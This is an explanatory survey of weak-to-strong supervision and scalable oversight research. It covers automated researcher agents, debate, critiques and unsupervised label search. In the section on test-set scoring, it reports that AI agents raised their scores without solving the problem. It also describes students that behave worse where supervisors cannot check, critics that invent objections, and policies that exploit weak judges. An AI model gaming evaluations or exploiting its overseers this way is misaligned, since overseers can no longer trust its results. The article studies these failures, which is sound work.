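The results for individual datasets were mixed. Le and colleagues report that their method was best or equal best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but they count transfer gain and net transfer separately, and the two are often the same number. Counting each transfer once, and splitting ties, their method came closest to the ceiling in 11 of 24 transfers. With the penalty, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on HH-RLHF helpfulness, whereas plain training had almost matched the supervisor. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it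 applied to did not fix this.

In a more practical test, the Llama reward models had to choose the best of four answers from UltraFeedback. Models trained with the penalty chose correctly 2.2 points more often on average than those given plain training. This is encouraging, but choosing among four existing answers is a much weaker test of a reward model than training a policy against it, which Le and colleagues left for later work.

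### Nine agents look for a better method

The largest reported improvement in PGR comes from an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for training methods (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026). The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is eight times as large. Both had to decide which of two chat answers was better.

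The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test pairs came partly from the same datasets and partly from two tests for reward models, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. First, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training on all the supervisor's labels
- training only on its confident labels
- drawing out the student's own judgement without any labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

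Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97.

The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have spent 112 hours. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of what many cheap attempts can achieve than of agents having better ideas than researchers.

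Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents less successful, because it kept them from running quick, small experiments before committing to large ones.

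Several of the agents' methods are variations on familiar ideas. One kept the half of the training pairs whose labels best fitted the student's own representations, for example because similar pairs had the same label, and reached a PGR of 0.75. A similar idea appears in Lang and colleagues' explanation of why students correct errors, in which a wrong label stands out if most similar examples are labelled correctly. Another method reached 0.93, partly by rewarding the student for confident predictions that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

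### How the posterior label model works

One method achieved a PGR of 0.78, and Anthropic later tried it on a much larger model. It treats the supervisor's label as evidence about the correct label and weighs it against the student's own prediction.

1. Before any training, the student says which answer it prefers, with several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Three wordings and two orders give six verdicts, each recorded as log P(A) − log P(B). Together they give a prior, the probability that A is better before the supervisor's label is taken into account.
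2. The method describes every pair by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the student's average verdict, how much the student's verdicts vary, and whether the two models agree.
3. It estimates from these features how often the supervisor would choose A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. It has no gold labels, so it picks the rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
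4. It combines the prior with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, which gives a new probability called the posterior.
5. The student trains on the posteriors. Its improved predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and the posteriors, and the cycle runs twice.

If the supervisor chooses A, the fourth step is

posterior = P(chooses A | A better) · prior / [P(chooses A | A better) · prior + P(chooses A | B better) · (1 − prior)].

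Suppose the student starts with a 40% probability that A is better. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better. If the supervisor chooses A, the student's posterior probability for A is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18), or 64%, so the student now favours A instead of B. If the two rates were 55% and 50%, the label would carry little information and the posterior would be 42%.

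The method therefore addresses a problem with noise-robust losses, which needed gold labels to identify where annotator B was wrong. If the student tends to prefer the correct answer on hard pairs, B's labels there will often conflict with its prior, and the method can learn to discount them. But if the student favours confident answers, as B does, it will agree with him on hard pairs. The method will then treat his labels as reliable where they are usually wrong, and strengthen the student's preference for the wrong answers.

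### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether a mathematics or coding solution was correct. They let themselves adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in code. It relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, and that judgement was much poorer for code.

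They then used the posterior label model to train Claude Sonnet 4 on helpfulness preferences with Anthropic's production systems. The best version raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls the method only one of the best, and its PGR of 0.78 was well below the highest.

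Wen, Qiu and colleagues trace the failure to the first step. Before training, the large model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. If a model gives both answers almost the same probability, the prior is close to 50% and applying Bayes' rule leaves the supervisor's label mostly unchanged. They suspect that this step didn't elicit all of the model's knowledge, because they only had it choose between the letters A and B. Letting it reason before choosing might produce a more useful prior, but they didn't try that.

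The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) says the results vanished in production, which is accurate for the one method in the trial. The trial shows that success with a 4-billion-parameter student is poor evidence of success with a frontier model. The researchers say that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. Because the trial tested neither the best method nor other ways of drawing out the student's opinion, it doesn't show that weak-to-strong training fails with large models.

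### Unlimited scoring against the test set

The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. A test set is meant to measure a method after its developers have chosen it, but the agents used the test score to decide what to try next. The test set therefore served as a validation set, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

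Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the score, even without misconduct. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.50 and chance moves each measurement by about 0.05. The best of 100 independent runs would typically score about 0.63, but retesting the method once would typically give about 0.50. The agents' attempts weren't independent and many were real improvements, so this example doesn't show how much of the 0.97 was luck. The test pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 don't correct for this inflation, because they contributed to the same score.

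Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected this. Limiting the number of submissions had little effect unless the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, since the main search used only the chat data. A PGR of 0.94 in mathematics would be hard to explain if the original result had been mostly luck. The drop to 0.47 in code suggests that part of the method's success depended on the task.

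Anthropic changed the design in a follow-up published in August 2026. Agents tried to reduce specific faults, such as concealing uncertainty, in small open models. For each fault, the agents improved scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers held out others for testing. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that the accepted methods may still have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Further work on production-grade models was still planned.

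HelpSteer3 leaves out medical advice and many disputed pairs, so a student that recovers 97% of the gap has learned to reproduce preferences that people could express fairly consistently. Even a perfect test on HelpSteer data would therefore provide little evidence of how well the student judges pairs like the two answers about combining medicines, where the human label itself would be unreliable.

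### Questions beyond the supervisor's knowledge

Yang, Shen and colleagues came closer to that case in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) by separating what the student knows from what its supervisor knows. They found that a student can behave well where its supervisor knows enough to check it, but worse where only the student has the relevant knowledge. The problem grew when they made only the student stronger and shrank when they made only the supervisor stronger.

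The researchers call this deception. In some of their experiments, the student's training included a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's, which gave it an incentive to behave differently where the supervisor couldn't check. But they also found a similar pattern without a conflicting goal, when they counted the cases that a student handled well after training on gold labels but badly after training on weak ones. A student that had learned the wrong thing from uninformative labels would produce the same result, so the count doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

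The 2026 paper *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses bias and variance to analyse the risks of training a policy on preference pairs labelled by a weaker model. The same distinction separates annotator B's systematic errors (bias) from annotator A's random ones (variance).

An average PGR can hide the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. Suppose a test has 900 questions within the supervisor's knowledge and 100 beyond it. The supervisor is right on 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, and the ceiling model is right on 90% of both. A student that reaches 90% on the first group but stays at 50% on the second scores 86% overall, compared with 77% for the supervisor and 90% for the ceiling model. Its PGR is 0.69, although it has gained nothing on the questions where the supervisor was weakest. Calculating PGR separately for each group would reveal this, but someone would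 have to supply gold labels for the 100 questions beyond the supervisor's knowledge.

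## Ways to label answers that the annotator cannot judge alone

A developer who needs labels for questions beyond her annotators' knowledge can give the annotators help, have them label only easier questions, or try to get labels without them. All three approaches still depend in some way on a weaker person or model. Researchers have mostly tested them on questions with an answer key, where success is easy to measure, and seldom on preference labels.

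### Critiques written by a model

An annotator who judges a program on her own has to search it for errors. If she gets a model-generated warning that the program fails on an empty file, she only has to run it on one to check. The evaluators who approved many wrong programs after RLHF had no such warnings.

A critique is useful only if the annotator can check it. If a critique of a medical answer includes the claim that one medicine slows the breakdown of another, a lay annotator has one more claim she can't judge, unless the critique cites a source she trusts.

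At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models criticise summaries for human evaluators, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for model-written code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes invented problems, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). An annotator who can't disprove an invented problem may reject the better answer. Annotators who find more flaws can also still choose the wrong answer, since both answers usually have some.

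Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better at critiquing answers, but also write answers that are harder to critique. Critiques will therefore remain as effective for better models only if the models' ability to critique improves at least as fast as their answers become harder to fault.

### Debate before a weaker judge

When an annotator has only one critic, nothing alerts her if it invents a problem. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one, so that the judge could reach the right verdict on a question she couldn't answer herself. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can only question it.

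In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued over several rounds about a story that they could read but the judge couldn't, then repeated each debate with the sides swapped. These debates made weaker judges more accurate, especially when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were also less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, but the consultant in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy would look better if the consultant could choose which answer to defend.

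The judges in the story experiments could understand the text but weren't shown it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks in which the judge could see all the information, including mathematics, code and logic. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Debate seems to help more when a judge lacks facts than when a judge lacks skill. It might help a lay annotator with the two medical answers if the debaters could quote a database of drug interactions, but it would help less if the annotator had to judge a proof they couldn't follow.

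*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people who were not experts in the topics debated. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

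Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not change significantly with a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started ten points lower, so the nine-point gap between the final figures is a more cautious estimate of debate's benefit. Even 57.6% is a poor basis for preference labels, since guessing would give 50%. Weighted voting among several participants did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also state that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

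Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the second change could be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate than the reverse.

### When a critic improves the label

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way of labelling answers for training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

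The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1. This measure averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The solve rates show how often each model solved the problems alone.

| Task | Strong model (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
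| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. A developer could check in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge, but only on questions with known answers.

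Where debate helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the policy for producing it. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer labelling a fixed set of answers can get most of the benefit from one critique.

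A very weak judge may do better if the two models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge then verified their conclusion. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A second pair of models showed no clear pattern.

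### Training a policy through debate

A policy trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and a test on fixed answers doesn't measure this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model, at the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were favourable, the writer's reward was 6/8 and the critic's was 2/8.

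Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, 74.7% with a critic, and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward instead of the judge. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. After the peak, accuracy stayed close to its highest level with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising. This difference matters more in practice than the one in peak accuracy, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

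The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

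Rebuttals may be more useful in training than in labelling fixed answers. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the writer rebut the critic made up for this. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, so the method doesn't need one. It has not been tested on essays or medical advice.

### Weak critics that suggest a revision

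The critics in these experiments were as capable as the model they criticised. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weaker model as the critic. Its feedback may be as simple as a suggestion to check a boundary case or add a missing condition, and the strong model uses its own knowledge to revise the answer. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or choose between answers.

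Revising answers using a weaker model's comments improved them before any training. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0% with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% itself. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with comments from a smaller Phi model.

Some of this gain probably comes from the second attempt rather than the comment. Jin and colleagues also tried comments that had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and Phi-4 still reached 68.3% on IFEval. Bai and colleagues had found that large models revised harmful answers almost as well without a critique. A comparison with revision alone would separate the two effects.

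The training method, on-policy critique distillation, aims to make the improvement permanent:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The weak model comments on each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. The method keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment itself is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model learns to predict each word of its original answer without the comment as it would with the comment in view.
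5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The loss in the fourth step is the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities without and with the comment, summed over the original answer. The student and teacher are the same model, but only the teacher's input includes the comment.

Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A small Qwen model's accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% after ten, and choosing the sixth round requires an answer key.

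The filter in the third step also needs an answer key, because it checks whether the revised answer is correct. A developer with the two medical answers has no key and couldn't apply the filter, while one who has a key could reward correct answers directly. The experiments therefore show that a weak model's comments can contain useful guidance, but not that a developer could pick out the useful comments on a task nobody can check. Jin and colleagues did not test the method on preference labels.

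### Labelling only the easier questions

A developer can also give unaided annotators only questions they can judge and rely on easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trained on easy examples also does better on hard ones. Hase and colleagues made the case for this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), and Sun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easy tasks and used them on harder ones.

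If annotator B labelled only easy pairs, 80% of his labels would be correct instead of 65%, and the reward model would not be trained on the pairs where he usually prefers the wrong answer. Its accuracy on the hard pairs would depend on what it had learned from the easy ones. If the correct answer to an easy question is usually the more confident one, "prefer correct answers" and "prefer confident answers" fit the labels about equally well, but they give opposite results on the hard pairs.

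In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material. Its labels for whether politicians' statements were true matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The classifier was also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

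The same classifier did better than the alternatives at detecting malicious computer commands when almost all the available training examples were safe. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, while no method that learned from the unbalanced examples exceeded 75%. One advantage of using an easy task is therefore that the developer can choose a balanced set of labels. But statements about numbers are very different from malicious commands, and a full reward model trained on moderately easy pairs might generalise better than this classifier.

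This approach also assumes that annotators know which questions are too hard for them. But participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment were sometimes wrong when they were almost certain. A lay reader may likewise think a fluent medical answer is easy to judge.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

If experts can judge the hard questions but charge a high price, the developer must decide how many of their labels to buy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice on yes-or-no language tasks like those of Burns and colleagues. They took good labels from the answer key and weak ones from a model with half a billion parameters. They trained the student, Llama 3 8B, on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

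Suppose a good label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. The table shows the mix of the two that gave the highest accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The label counts are approximate because they are calculated from shares rounded to the nearest tenth.

| Budget | Weak labels | Good labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 1,220 | 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 420 | 980 | 82% |
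| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mix had nine weak labels for every good one. At $0.10 per weak label and $1 per good one, ten labels cost $1.90, so the budget pays for about 1,350 labels. About 135 of these are good, and the money is split almost equally between the two kinds. If an expert took twenty minutes over each good label, the 135 would take 45 hours.

Weak labels are worth buying at first because they teach the student what the task is. Once there are enough, more add little, and the money is better spent correcting what the student has learned. A developer who can afford thousands of good labels should buy no weak ones. Putting two worked examples in each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same cost, probably because it made the task clearer to the student.

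More capable models seem to need fewer good labels. On the MMLU exam questions, training on 256 to 1,024 good labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability but did not work reliably for the 8B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with only ten good labels, though it had already received extensive training of other kinds.

The weak labels in this experiment contained a small model's natural errors. Annotator B's preference for confident answers would be easier for a model to copy than those errors, so if he supplied the cheap labels, the developer would probably need more good labels to undo that preference. Mallen and Belrose didn't test preference labels, on which even the experts may disagree.

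### Sending selected answers to an expert

A developer can buy expert labels for the examples where they are most likely to help, rather than for random ones. Mallen and Belrose trained the student on weak labels, then bought good labels for the examples on which its prediction was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. It made no difference at the other budgets, and results typically varied by one to three points between runs. The developer also has to pause training to wait for the experts.

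This rule sends an expert the examples on which the student is unsure, and those aren't always the ones it gets wrong. Such routing is less likely to find a systematic error as the error gets worse. A student that reproduces annotator B's choices gives B's preferred answer a probability of 80% on easy pairs and 70% on hard ones, so the expert would see the hard pairs first. But if B chose the wrong answer on 95% of hard pairs, the student would be very confident about them and the expert would see them last.

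Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested expert feedback on tasks without an answer key. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments, using stronger Claude models in place of human experts. A weaker reward model, based on the policy itself, scored most of the answers, while the expert wrote detailed assessments of a small number. Ye and Benton regularly retrained the reward model on the expert's assessments of the policy's latest answers.

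Training against the weak reward model alone recovered 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. With regular expert feedback, the story-writing model recovered about 80% using up to twenty times fewer assessments than if the expert had scored every answer, and the planning model recovered all of it with ten times fewer. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reasons, became unreliable much sooner.

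When choosing answers for the expert to assess, Ye and Benton tried those on which the weak reward model's scores varied most and those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither led to a better reward model than random selection. They tested this only with assessments placed in the reward model's prompt, so selection might still matter for retraining. The research Lambert describes, in which people label selected difficult pairs, had better results, perhaps because it divided the work between people and models whose errors differ.

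These tasks are closer to preference labelling than mathematics is, because someone has to judge the quality of each answer. But the same Claude model gave the feedback and scored the final result, so a policy that learned to match Claude's preferences would score well whether or not people shared them. The method may also still require too many assessments for human experts. Even after a twentyfold reduction, about 7,500 stories had to be assessed, which would take a person 2,500 hours at twenty minutes each.

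### Searching for labels that predict one another

If even experts can't judge the answers, the developer can try to get labels from what a model learned in pretraining. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a search that uses no labels from people. It looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from the others:

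score = α · Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where the sum runs over all the labelled examples and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the model has to label claims about which of two actions is more harmless. Given that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model will predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a test of the code. Labels that mark both claims as true score highly because they fit one idea of harmlessness. The score's second term rules out contradictions, such as labelling answer A better than B and B better than A.

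The number of possible label sets is far too large to try them all, so the search improves one set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one that already has a label.
3. The model reads the other labelled examples and predicts the label for this one.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the search tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
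5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T gets smaller as the search goes on.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, then trains the model on the resulting labels.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. T begins at 10, so the search accepts a loss of 2 points 82% of the time. By the thousandth step, T is about 1.3 and the chance has fallen to 21%. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

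Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested the search on preference labels as well as on questions with known answers. The preference test used Alpaca, a dataset of paired answers to everyday requests, with the majority vote of four people as the gold label. Llama 3 70B performed better when trained on the search's labels than on Alpaca's own training labels, each of which came from one person. On mathematics and common misconceptions, training on the search's labels matched training on gold labels. The search's labels also worked better than gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, perhaps because their errors were consistent with the model's understanding of the task.

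Without the contradiction rule, the search for preference labels almost always gave every pair the same label, a result that is perfectly predictable but useless.

### The reward model trained without human labels

The researchers then used a version of the search to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs by which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest, and a reward model learned from these labels. They trained one assistant against this reward model and another against a reward model trained on Anthropic's production human labels. Both trained for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, code and instruction following.

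A production reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that the human labels were more accurate in those last two areas.

This is the strongest evidence here that a developer could replace human preference labels when training a capable model. But the scoring model was closely related to the model that labelled the pairs, so the two may share biases and errors. If Anthropic trained the scoring model on human preferences, that training would instead have favoured the other assistant. The result would be easier to interpret if people had compared the answers.

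The search may have elicited more from Claude Sonnet 4 than Wen, Qiu and colleagues' posterior label model later did, because the search showed Claude other labelled pairs. Without examples, the Llama models often did no better than chance, though they evidently had the knowledge to do much better.

### Preferences that the model doesn't already represent

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task that the search could not solve. They created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They did not give the model this rule, and it picked the better poem no more often than chance.

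The search failed because it had no information about the researchers' taste. It can only find labels that fit the pretrained model's existing concepts, and the model's concept of a good poem does not involve the sun, so more poems would not help. The HelpSteer3 rule for an outdated football answer has the same problem, since a model is unlikely to infer when such an answer should keep its full correctness score.

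A developer can put such a rule into words and have the search label which answer follows it better, much as an AI labeller applies a principle in constitutional AI. People would no longer have to judge each answer, but they would still have to write down what they want and check that the model applies it as they intend. They can't do this for a preference they recognise in examples but can't describe.

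The search can also settle on the wrong idea without any sign of failure. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly labels examples using the model's own earlier labels. It needs less compute than the search and had produced labels of similar accuracy. When they added a sentence to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution, most of the methods they tested lost more than ten points of accuracy. When they changed the tense of a solution instead, most lost less than two points, so the damage seems to depend on how prominent the misleading feature is to the model.

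With the politicians' statements, the cheaper method also followed political leaning more closely than truth. If confidence is more prominent to a model than medical accuracy, a search could produce labels that favour confident answers and are perfectly consistent with each other, and the developer would need gold labels to notice.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a general account of why such methods work. It treats search, debate and repeated self-labelling as ways of finding behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability. When a few labels fit several explanations, these methods favour the one that is simplest for the model. That is sensible when the simplest explanation is true, but a common misconception can be just as simple for the model if it appeared often in its training data.

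### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics for getting honest reports when nobody can check them, compares the answers of several models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a weak model, which they call the expert, to predict what one model will answer. The expert makes the prediction twice, before and after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

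score = log P(first model's answer | second model's answer) − log P(first model's answer),

added up over all the models and experts.

If the expert gives the first model's answer a probability of 20%, then raises it to 40% after reading the second model's answer, the second model gains log 2, or 0.69. If the expert instead lowers it to 10%, the second model loses 0.69. The idea is that an informative answer helps to predict what others will write, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem, for example, can often guess where others went wrong.

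The developer pairs the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and uses the pair as a preference label for DPO training, without asking the weak expert to judge which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that fine-tuning had made less truthful. Training with a 135-million-parameter expert recovered most of the lost truthfulness and worked better than using labels from an AI judge of the same size or one with 7 billion parameters.

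In evaluation tests, AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and still worked with models more than 100 times the expert's size. These tests all used questions with known answers, so nobody has shown that the preference labels the method produces match good judgements of open-ended answers.

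Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by changing its answer while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption if there are many participants and experts with varied beliefs.

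Honesty in these theorems means that a model reports what it believes, which can still be wrong. If four of five models wrongly believe that two medicines are safe together, an answer repeating that belief may help the expert predict the other three. The one correct answer would score higher only if the expert could infer from it what the other models get wrong, and a very small expert may not know enough about medicine to do that. The growing overlap between models' mistakes that Goel and colleagues measured would make this situation more common. The test on the untruthful model doesn't address this problem, because fine-tuning had only suppressed answers the model could give before.
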